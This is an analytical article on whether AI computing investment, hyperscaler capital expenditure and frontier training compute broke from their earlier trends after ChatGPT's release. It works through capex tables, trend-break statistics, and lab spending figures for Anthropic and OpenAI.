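# Did AI training compute break from trend after ChatGPT? The 2023–2025 investment wave as evidence

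## What is the post-ChatGPT investment wave, and what would count as a break in trend?

The post-ChatGPT investment wave is the steep rise in spending on AI computing that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals soon had hundreds of millions of users. Training and running such systems takes very large numbers of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia made most of these chips, and its AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI. The biggest buyers were the hyperscalers, the largest operators of clouds and data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such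 as buildings, power equipment and chips, rose from $159 billion in 2022 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

The investment wave bears on whether AI could advance suddenly. Developers make a model through a training run, one very long computation over its training data, and models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. Chips improve fairly gradually. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, though the gains were uneven. There was almost no improvement through mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Budgets aren't limited in the same way. If a striking result can persuade companies to triple their spending within a couple of years, the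 largest training runs might triple too, in addition to any gains from better chips, and a forecast that extends a smooth curve would miss the increase.

Nobody had watched this happen on a large scale before 2022. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes what may be a small precedent. It suggests that between 2010 and 2018, researchers ran experiments that used much less hardware than they had access to, noticed that bigger runs gave better results, and scaled up fast until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but is not confident in it, and those runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

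### Four series and their units

People use "AI compute boom" to describe growth in how much companies spend, the computing power chipmakers sell, the computing power AI labs hold, or the size of the largest training run. These four quantities can change at different rates.

Dollars are the easiest to observe because listed companies must report them, but capex is a loose measure of AI because it includes buildings as well as chips. Companies also define capex differently on their earnings calls, and only some include finance leases (long leases that work much like purchases). Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* instead uses financial filings to add up cash spending and new finance leases in the same way for every company.

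Measuring sales of computing power requires a common unit because a chip from 2025 can do far more computation than one from 2020. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. The estimated 226,324 older A100s that Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 count as only 71,362 H100e. The conversion uses speeds from specification sheets, and for most of the sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is roughly twice the bottom.

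Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of those were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

"Held by labs" means the computing power a lab can use, whoever owns it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies, while Google's lab, DeepMind, gets only part of Google's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The last figure is only about 10 to 15% of the computing power then running in the world.

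A growth factor is the multiple by which a quantity grows in a year. OpenAI's total rose about seventeenfold in two years. Because growth compounds, that is a growth factor of about 4.1, since 4.1 times 4.1 is roughly 17.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments and all later use of the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, that its GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Outsiders rarely have clear information about the largest run, so analysts often follow a group of frontier models, such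 as those that ranked in the top 5 or top 10 by training compute when they were released. The training compute of top-5 language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020.

### From dollars to a training run

Analysts who know what hardware a developer used can estimate training compute as training time × number of cores × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate, the formula given by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through a small example, iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. It trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, which each peak at 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21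 FLOP.

To bring money in, replace the number of chips and their speed with what someone paid for them:

> Training compute = (dollars spent on chips) × (computing power per dollar) × (share given to one run) × (length of the run) × (utilization)

The units are consistent, since dollars times FLOP/s per dollar gives a speed, and a speed times seconds gives FLOP. The equation is true by definition and implies nothing about causation. It is useful because any spending that doesn't lead to a bigger training run must be accounted for by one of the other four terms.

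"Dollars spent on chips" means the purchase cost of all the chips running when the run takes place. This differs from a year's capex, which also covers land, construction and chips that haven't been installed yet. The share is the lab's fraction of the world's chips multiplied by the run's fraction of the lab's chips.

This example applies the identity to invented round numbers. In the starting case, all buyers together have spent $100 billion on chips. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s costs $25,000, so a dollar buys 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The largest training run uses 2.5% of the total computing capacity for 10 million seconds, or just under four months.

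| | Start | Dollars double, nothing else changes | Dollars double, new chips all serve users | Dollars double, chip prices double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on chips | $100bn | $200bn | $200bn | $200bn |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Share given to one run | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Length (seconds) | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
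| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |

Only one of the three doublings makes the largest training run bigger. If all the new chips go to inference (running finished models for users), the largest run uses the same number of chips as before, and its share halves because the total has doubled. If chip prices double, the extra money buys no additional chips.

The share term needs the most scrutiny because it starts small and can change a lot. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that wants a record run can take chips away from experiments, or train for longer, without anybody spending more on chips. So a jump in the size of the largest run would not prove a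 jump in spending.

For the top-10 runs since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6x a year. A direct estimate of training compute gives 4.2x, and the two differ because the records for many models lack one figure or another. Utilization may have added a further 1.1x, though only 22 models have data on it. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in the three main terms. Longer runs need no extra chips, but run length cannot keep growing forever, since a run that lasted for years would produce a model already out of date.

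### Slope breaks and level jumps

A series can leave its earlier path in two ways that matter here. A slope break is a lasting change in the growth factor. A level jump is a one-time step above or below the old trend line, after which growth may resume at the old rate. Suppose a series has been doubling every year and something happens just after year 0:

| Year | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
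| Old trend, 2x a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Slope break, to 4x a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Level jump, to twice the old trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The slope break and the level jump both produce a fourfold rise in year 1, so an observer would have to wait for year 2 to tell them apart. The difference matters a good deal for forecasts, because after the level jump the series stays exactly one year ahead of its old schedule, while after the slope break its lead grows every year. For a quantity that was already growing 5x a year, even a threefold level jump equals only about eight months of ordinary growth.

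Chip sales are a flow, measured per quarter, while the chips a lab can use are a stock that builds up from past sales, which complicates comparisons between the two. If we treat the level-jump row as yearly purchases and assume that no chips wear out, the stock approaches twice its old path gradually. It is about 1.5 times that path in year 1, 1.8 times in year 2 and 1.9 times in year 3. For a few years, a level jump in purchases therefore looks like faster growth in the stock.

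Statisticians have a standard tool for separating the two kinds of change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set it out for medical researchers. Here is their basic equation, with a logarithm on the left so that steady multiplication becomes a straight line:

> log Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·T·X

Y is the series, T is time counted from the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β1 is the slope of the earlier trend, β2 is the level jump, and β3 is the slope break. In the table, the slope-break row has β2 = 0 and β3 = log 2, and the level-jump row has β2 = log 2 and β3 = 0. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide which kind of change they expect, and after what lag, before looking at the data, because choosing the best-fitting shape afterwards will sometimes fit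 noise. It is too late to do this for ChatGPT because researchers have already seen the curves.

### ChatGPT as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions sharply without researchers arranging it, so they can try to estimate its effect from what happens next. The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The example uses 59 months of records of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. After the ban, admissions were about 11% below the level implied by the earlier trend. Such a study needs a shock with a clear date, an earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the shock, and a comparison that the shock did not affect.

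Analysts do not agree on whether to date the investment wave from ChatGPT's release. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth in capex and new capacity had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI instead starts its capex trend at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The choice hardly matters for yearly data, though it might for quarterly data.

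The trend before ChatGPT is less well documented, and how much less depends on the series. Estimates of training compute go back to 2010, and company accounts provide a long record of capex. Epoch AI's chip sales data start only in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, so they cover less than a year before ChatGPT, and only for one firm. The data on computing power held by labs all come from after ChatGPT, because OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time and its figures begin at the end of 2023. A claim that chip sales or lab capacity broke from trend therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about the years before ChatGPT.

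The comparison is the weakest point. In the Italian case, some other change in those months, such as a new diagnostic test, might have moved the admissions figures. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list the usual remedies: follow a group that the event did not affect, find places that it reached at different times, or see what happens when the cause is withdrawn. None of these is easy to apply to ChatGPT, because a company with no stake in AI is a poor comparison for Microsoft, ChatGPT reached the whole industry at once, and nobody has withdrawn it.

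Other things also changed within months of ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the quarter before the launch, when the chip first went on sale, and about 32,000 in the quarter of the launch. GPT-4 followed the next spring. A much better chip might have raised sales by itself, and a much better model might have raised budgets even without a popular chatbot. A clean break in late 2022 or 2023, even one visible in all four series, would therefore fit the chip, the model or the chatbot as an explanation about equally well.

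## How much did spending rise, and when did it leave its earlier path?

Hyperscaler capex is almost five times as high in 2026 as it was in 2022. Spending fell slightly in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and first passed the level implied by its earlier growth in 2025. The annual totals in the table come from the asset manager Vanguard, and the 2026 total is partly a forecast because the year has not ended. The "earlier path" column starts from the 2022 total and extends the average growth of the two years before it.

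| Year | Capex ($bn) | Change on previous year | Earlier path ($bn) | Actual compared with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | | |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | 159 | |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 204 | −24% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 261 | −8% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 334 | +25% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% | 427 | +82% |

Spending grew by a factor of 1.64 between 2020 and 2022, or about 1.28 per year (the square root of 1.64). A projection at that rate from the end of 2022 would have been too high for 2023 and 2024, and then much too low.

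Capex rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2026, or 1.72x a year. Its earlier path was growth of 1.28x a year, so since the dip capex has grown about 1.34x a year relative to that path (1.72 / 1.28).

The 1.34x figure describes how steeply spending has climbed since 2023, but it is a somewhat generous measure of the break from trend because 2023 was the low point. A company that postponed a purchase from 2023 to 2024 would raise the growth measured from 2023 without spending any more overall. From 2022 to 2026, spending grew 1.49x a year, and the excess over the earlier path was only 1.16x a year. The 1.16x figure is a fairer measure of how far the whole period after ChatGPT departed from trend.

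From 2023 through 2025, the companies spent $811 billion in total, close to the $798 billion they would have spent on the earlier path. Almost all of the extra money, about $350 billion, falls in 2026. What the companies bought may still have changed before then, since they can buy more AI chips within a flat budget. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of AI computing power surged in 2023 even as total capex dipped.

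Fitting the interrupted time series equation to the seven totals, with the event at the start of 2023, gives growth of 1.28x a year before the event and 1.72x a year after, plus a one-time drop of about 29%. Moving the event a year later gives growth of 1.17x a year before and 1.80x after, with a one-time jump of about 21%. The earlier date fits somewhat better, but this is weak evidence with four coefficients and only seven data points. Both fits show a large slope break, but the sign of the level change depends on whether 2023 counts as before or after the event.

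### Which companies the totals cover

Vanguard does not name the companies behind its totals or define capex. The best check is Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review that adds up capex and finance leases for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Both report $416 billion for 2025, but for 2024 Platformonomics reports $251 billion and Vanguard reports $241 billion, so the two series cannot cover the same spending.

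The 2026 total may include a fifth company. Vanguard's $777 billion is $37 billion above the most that the four companies together expected to spend when they reported results in October. One guess is that the total includes Oracle but leaves out finance leases, which might explain the whole pattern because the two amounts would be similar and offset each other. Whether this is right matters little for the growth factors, because a $50 billion error in the 2026 total would only change the 1.72 to 1.68.

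Widening the group does not change the growth rate much either. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 cloud and internet companies, whose capex rose 72% in the year to mid-2025, close to Vanguard's 73% for calendar 2025. Their capex also rose as a share of revenue, from under 9% in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025, so revenue growth alone does not explain the increase.

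The combined total hides large differences between companies in 2023. The table uses figures from Platformonomics, except the 2026 guidance, which comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 total ($bn) | 2026 guidance ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS fell | AWS doubled | +61% (AWS +81%) | 134.7 | 220 |
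| Alphabet | roughly flat | +63% | +74% | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | fell | +40% | +84% | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% | 118 | 170 |

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner at the time, raised its capex by 45% in the year when AWS and Meta cut theirs. The 3% dip in the total therefore combines Microsoft's increase with cuts elsewhere, and the reasons for those cuts matter for any claim about ChatGPT's effect. Alphabet's spending rose sharply only in 2024. Microsoft's capex growth peaked that year, while the other three increased their spending faster in 2025 or expect to in 2026.

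### A longer baseline

Three data points make a poor baseline, especially when growth was 35% in one year and 21% in the next. Growth might have kept slowing on its own, or 2022 might have been a weak year in a faster trend.

Platformonomics provides enough for a rough estimate of growth before 2020. Its four companies had spent about $1.6 trillion in total by the end of 2025. Taking away its figures for 2024 and 2025 ($667 billion together) and Vanguard's for 2020 to 2023 ($541 billion) leaves about $390 billion for all the years before 2020. If spending had grown by a constant factor g each year until it reached $97 billion in 2020, the earlier years would add up to:

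> 97/g + 97/g² + 97/g³ + … = 97 / (g − 1)

Setting this equal to 390 gives a g of about 1.25. Because the $1.6 trillion is rounded, any g from 1.22 to 1.28 would fit. The mismatch between the two sources adds uncertainty. If Vanguard leaves out leases and its early totals are 10% too low for this purpose, g is about 1.32.

The next table shows how the results move with the baseline. All rows start from the 2022 total of $159 billion.

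| Earlier growth factor | Basis | Path in 2024 ($bn) | Path in 2026 ($bn) | Excess a year, 2023–26 | Excess a year, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 2022 alone | 234 | 345 | 1.41x | 1.22x |
| 1.25 | long-run estimate | 248 | 388 | 1.37x | 1.19x |
| 1.28 | 2020 to 2022 | 261 | 427 | 1.34x | 1.16x |
| 1.35 | 2021 alone | 290 | 529 | 1.27x | 1.10x |

Capex in 2026 is above its earlier path under every reasonable baseline, and on the long-run estimate it is twice as high. Spending first exceeds the path in 2025 in every row except the top one, where it is already 3% above in 2024. Moving the starting year from 2023 to 2022 changes the result more than switching between any two of these baselines does.

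### Epoch AI's series and its starting date

The most careful published series is Epoch AI's count from company filings. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and includes finance leases. By this count, the companies' combined capital expenditure has grown 70% a year since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $770 billion in 2026.

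Epoch AI chose this starting date rather than estimating it from the data, so "70% a year since GPT-4" describes growth after that date but is not evidence that anything changed then. The choice also raises the number, because early 2023 was close to the bottom of the dip. In Vanguard's annual totals, growth averages 64% a year from 2023 to 2025 and 38% a year from 2022 to 2025.

The trend has predicted spending well so far. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the actual figure was $156.1 billion, a difference of less than 1%. But a forecast one quarter ahead is an easy test. Assuming growth of only 50% a year from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given $155.6 billion, also within 1%.

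### Spending in late 2026

The later quarters are more informative because they are further from the projection. Fitzgerald puts capex for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Their capex grew 66% in all of 2025, so growth has sped up again.

Amazon spent the most, at $78.7 billion, up 118% from a year earlier. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, up 114%, and Meta $34.9 billion, up 80%. Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the combined total for a year earlier implies that Microsoft's rose by only about 30%, the slowest growth of the four, although Microsoft had moved first. Limited supply is part of the reason. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy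 Hood, blamed third parties for delivering capacity late and said that demand still exceeded supply.

At the start of 2026, company statements and analysts' projections suggested slower growth than Epoch AI's trend. The four companies' guidance then totaled about $640 billion, 54% more than they spent in 2025. By October, their guidance had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, 73% to 78% more than in 2025. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the final quarter to meet that guidance, about what they spent in the third.

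The faster growth may not last. Vanguard also gives analysts' consensus forecasts, which put capex at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and 2029 and about $1.2 trillion in 2028 and 2030, so growth would nearly stop after 2027. The old path, at 1.28x a year, reaches $1.15 trillion in 2030. If both the forecasts and the 1.28x baseline are right, spending will have risen far above the old path only temporarily and will be back on trend by the end of the decade. With the long-run baseline of 1.25x, spending in 2030 would still be about a quarter above its path.

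These forecasts deserve limited weight, because the companies' own guidance for the current year rose by roughly $80 billion to $100 billion in nine months. But falling free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, is at least one reason to expect some slowing. It came to $62 billion for the four companies over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Borrowing or new revenue will have to fund more of the growth from here. The companies don't seem deterred, and their early statements about 2027 all indicate higher spending.

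### What capex counts and what it leaves out

Some of the mismatch between capex and AI computing inflates the totals, and some of it shrinks them.

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known example of spending that inflates the capex totals. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's capex in 2025, and the other $38 billion went to the rest of the company, which includes retail warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. Excluding Amazon's non-AWS spending from both 2024 and 2025 raises the four companies' capex growth in 2025 from 66% to 71%. In the third quarter of 2026, the same exclusion lowers growth from 84% to about 77%, because Amazon's spending outside AWS grew to roughly two and a half times its level a year before, and AWS's share of Amazon's capex fell to about 65%.

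Even in data center spending, only part of the money buys computers. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. A building paid for in 2026 may receive its first chips a year later and house several more generations of chips after that. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly notes that some spending goes to future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems.

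Finance leases have the opposite effect, because the leased servers do not appear as a cash payment for equipment. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of infrastructure this way in 2025, about a quarter of its total, while Alphabet uses no finance leases. A series built only from cash-flow statements, such as the five-company index in Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*, therefore understates Microsoft's spending but not Alphabet's. The index still shows capex growing more than twice as fast as revenue since 2021, so the broad result does not depend on how analysts treat leases.

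The totals almost entirely exclude some projects. Meta's large data center in Louisiana belongs to a separate company in which Meta holds 20%. Meta will pay to use the site and book those payments as operating costs. By October 2026, it had such stakes in projects in Louisiana and Texas with a combined expected cost of $41 billion. Payment timing creates smaller gaps. At the end of 2025, Amazon had received more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had not yet paid for.

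Rented computing is, in principle, the largest omission. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a smaller cloud company under an ordinary contract, the chips count toward the smaller company's capex and appear in none of these series. The totals probably understate the growth in money going into AI computing since 2022, because AI servers have taken a growing share of capex and more of the activity has moved to outside owners. The size of the understatement is hard to estimate.

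### What the labs spend

AI labs' computing costs have grown much faster than hyperscaler capex. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending is growing about 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

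Anthropic's recent figures come from the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before listing its shares, and amended in November. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, uses the filing to report computing expense of $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months of the year. The difference matches the first-half figure of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra also gives the ratio of revenue to computing expense for the second quarter, which implies an expense of about $5.6 billion for that quarter, leaving about $3.4 billion for the first.

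The annual growth factor of 4 is consistent with these numbers. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would spend $39.5 billion in a year, about 91 times the 2023 figure. The middle of that quarter is roughly 3.1 years after the middle of 2023, so spending grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. Nine-month spending also rose from $4.4 billion in 2025 to $18.8 billion in 2026, a factor of 4.3.

OpenAI started from a higher level than Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be near $29 billion, still less than OpenAI's.

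Adding these sums to hyperscaler capex would count some hardware twice, because much of the rent labs pay covers the cost of machines already included in capex. Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of servers and rents them to a lab for $1.5 billion a year over six years. The cloud company reports $6 billion of capex on them in the first year and nothing afterwards, while the lab reports $1.5 billion of spending in each of the six years.

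The example also helps explain how a lab's spending can quadruple in a year when capex grows by 70% or 80%. A lab that starts small can grow faster than total computing capacity by renting a larger share of it. In 2023 Anthropic's computing bill was about 0.3% of hyperscaler capex, so it had plenty of room to do this. Its fourfold growth is little evidence for or against a break in trend, because the company was founded in 2021 and the figures start in 2023, leaving no earlier path for comparison.

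Signed contracts give a rough minimum for next year's spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. Only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized rate, so without many more short-notice deals, Anthropic's growth would slow well below 4x.

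Anthropic's computing expense rose 78% between the second and third quarters, but part of that increase may reflect higher prices rather than more computing. About $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute, around half of the total, came under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to the filing, this compute cost "significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, and Anthropic had used none of it in the second quarter, the amount of computing it bought would have risen by only about 48%.

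## How much of the rise can be put down to ChatGPT?

ChatGPT very probably brought the investment wave forward and may have made it larger, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate what percentage of the rise it caused. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were all expanding AI computing before the launch, and OpenAI already had a stronger model. Almost all of the spending above the earlier trend came in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when companies had many newer results to react to.

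### The case for ChatGPT

The strongest evidence comes from Nvidia. On 24 May 2023 the company forecast revenue of $11 billion for its May–July quarter, up 53% from $7.19 billion the quarter before. Explaining the jump to analysts that day, chief executive Jensen Huang said Nvidia already had both of its current chip generations, Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100), in full production when "the ChatGPT moment" came, and then had to buy far more supply for the second half of the year. The finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the rise in demand to generative AI and large language models, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

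Huang's account is useful because it describes a change of plan. Nvidia had scheduled production to meet the demand it expected, including demand for its new chip, and the orders that followed ChatGPT exceeded that demand. As a chip supplier, Nvidia has an interest in calling ChatGPT a turning point, but it also spent its own money on the extra supply.

ChatGPT itself also needed more computing power. Around the end of January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had reached its capacity limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The message is in court documents that the technology news site GeekWire reviewed.

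Competitors also reacted, though not always by immediately spending more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that ChatGPT and the new image generators led the company to set up a second AI group to build products. Alphabet declared an internal "Code Red", but Platformonomics notes that more than a year passed before Alphabet noticeably sped up its infrastructure building.

Analysts who date the boom to ChatGPT do so only loosely. In his remark to CIO Dive, John Dinsdale pointed to the launch itself, but in September 2025 his firm, Synergy Research Group, treated the previous eight quarters as the "GenAI period", which would put the start in the third quarter of 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Neither date is based on a test for a break in the trend.

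### What was already under way in 2022

Nvidia announced the H100 on 22 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. It promised roughly ten times the performance of the previous generation and marketed the chip for large language models and recommendation systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet* (2022). By 20 September, the H100 was in full production, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were building cloud services around it (NVIDIA, 2022). Some of the growth in 2023 would therefore have happened without ChatGPT, as customers moved to a better chip. But the new chip alone does not explain why Nvidia had to raise its own orders so sharply. Kress also reported strong interest in the older Ampere chips, which the H100's release does not explain, although she added that Nvidia often sells two generations side by side.

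Microsoft began funding OpenAI even earlier, with a $1 billion investment in 2019. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, a deal it kept private until January 2023. Microsoft invested $10 billion that month, soon after ChatGPT's release, but the companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the investment, Nadella was writing to colleagues about the risks of depending on OpenAI, according to GeekWire's account of his court testimony. ChatGPT might still have affected the final decision. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the next investment depended on reaching $100 million in revenue, and a hit product made that target much easier to reach.

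The hardware Microsoft had built for OpenAI by then was large for its time but small by later standards. It used tens of thousands of A100s, and Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said it cost "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars, TechCentral reported. Platformonomics' growth rates imply that Microsoft's capex rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $41 billion in 2023. Even a $1 billion system would equal less than a tenth of that increase. By May 2024, Microsoft said it was adding the equivalent of five supercomputers a month, each with 14,400 H100s (Lockwood, *Microsoft supercomputers*). The earlier projects show that Microsoft would have kept building for OpenAI without ChatGPT, but not that it would have built nearly this fast.

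OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than three months before it released ChatGPT, and put the model on sale in March 2023. Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said that OpenAI's board had been discussing a chat product for months. Without the November launch, the public would probably have had a similar or better chatbot before long. This is a bigger problem than the H100 for the claim that ChatGPT caused the rise, because the launch probably brought the shock forward by only a short time.

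Meta's plans are the best documented. On 26 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT, Meta (2022) told investors to expect capex of $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, up from $32 billion to $33 billion in 2022. It attributed "substantially all" of the growth to AI capacity. Meta had already spent $9.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2022, more than double the $4.3 billion it spent a year earlier.

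Meta bought its early H100s mostly for AI other than chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that Meta had been short of chips for Reels, its short-video product. To compete with TikTok, Meta wanted to recommend posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so its systems had to choose among hundreds of millions of posts instead of thousands. Zuckerberg decided to order enough chips for that work and then double the order in case another need arose, which he expected to involve training large models, probably for content.

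Zuckerberg's later account of the purchase fits what he said at the time. Mellor (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend*, reported that October that Zuckerberg had admitted failing to anticipate AI-driven selection of content. Companies also kept buying chips for recommendation systems after ChatGPT. Kress named these systems in May 2023 as a driver of Nvidia's growth, so social media feeds accounted for part of the first year's boom in AI chips.

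Platformonomics' growth rates imply that Meta spent about $28 billion in 2023, some $6 billion below the bottom of the spending range it had announced in October 2022. If ChatGPT raised Meta's spending on AI that year, other factors reduced its total spending by more.

### Why spending fell in 2023

Overbuilding during the pandemic is one likely reason. In the first nine months of 2022, Meta spent 68% more on property and equipment than a year earlier, while its revenue was flat. Its free cash flow fell from $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2021 to $173 million a year later. Meta told investors it was cutting back after "a substantial investment cycle" and would focus on efficiency. But it still planned to raise capex in 2023, so overbuilding can't fully account for the later cut.

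A change in what Meta wanted to build probably explains more of it. Platformonomics describes the cut as part of a turn toward AI, and in its third-quarter 2023 results, Meta mentioned construction at sites using a data center design it had announced in late 2022. When projects wait for a new design, their spending moves from one year into the next.

According to Platformonomics, Alphabet had held capex flat or slightly down for a few years and skipped its usual round of equipment replacement. Platformonomics also calls the 2023 fall in Amazon's cloud capex unprecedented. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said in May 2023 that demand for infrastructure based on general-purpose processors remained weak, even as orders for AI chips surged.

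Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation for companies this rich. At the end of September 2022, Meta held $41.8 billion in cash and securities. It had just borrowed $9.9 billion and had bought back $6.6 billion of its own shares that quarter. A company in that position can finance a data center at 5% interest. Rates could still have mattered indirectly, by weakening the advertising market or making shareholders less patient with big projects.

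The 2023 dip makes later growth look faster than it otherwise would. If Meta had spent $36.5 billion in 2023, the middle of its range, and its actual amount in 2024, Vanguard's capex total would have grown by about 48% in 2024 instead of 56%. If Meta postponed some of its 2023 spending to 2024, the correction should be larger. The dip also makes the start of the boom harder to date, because cuts to ordinary servers and construction in 2023 hid any increase in the companies' AI spending.

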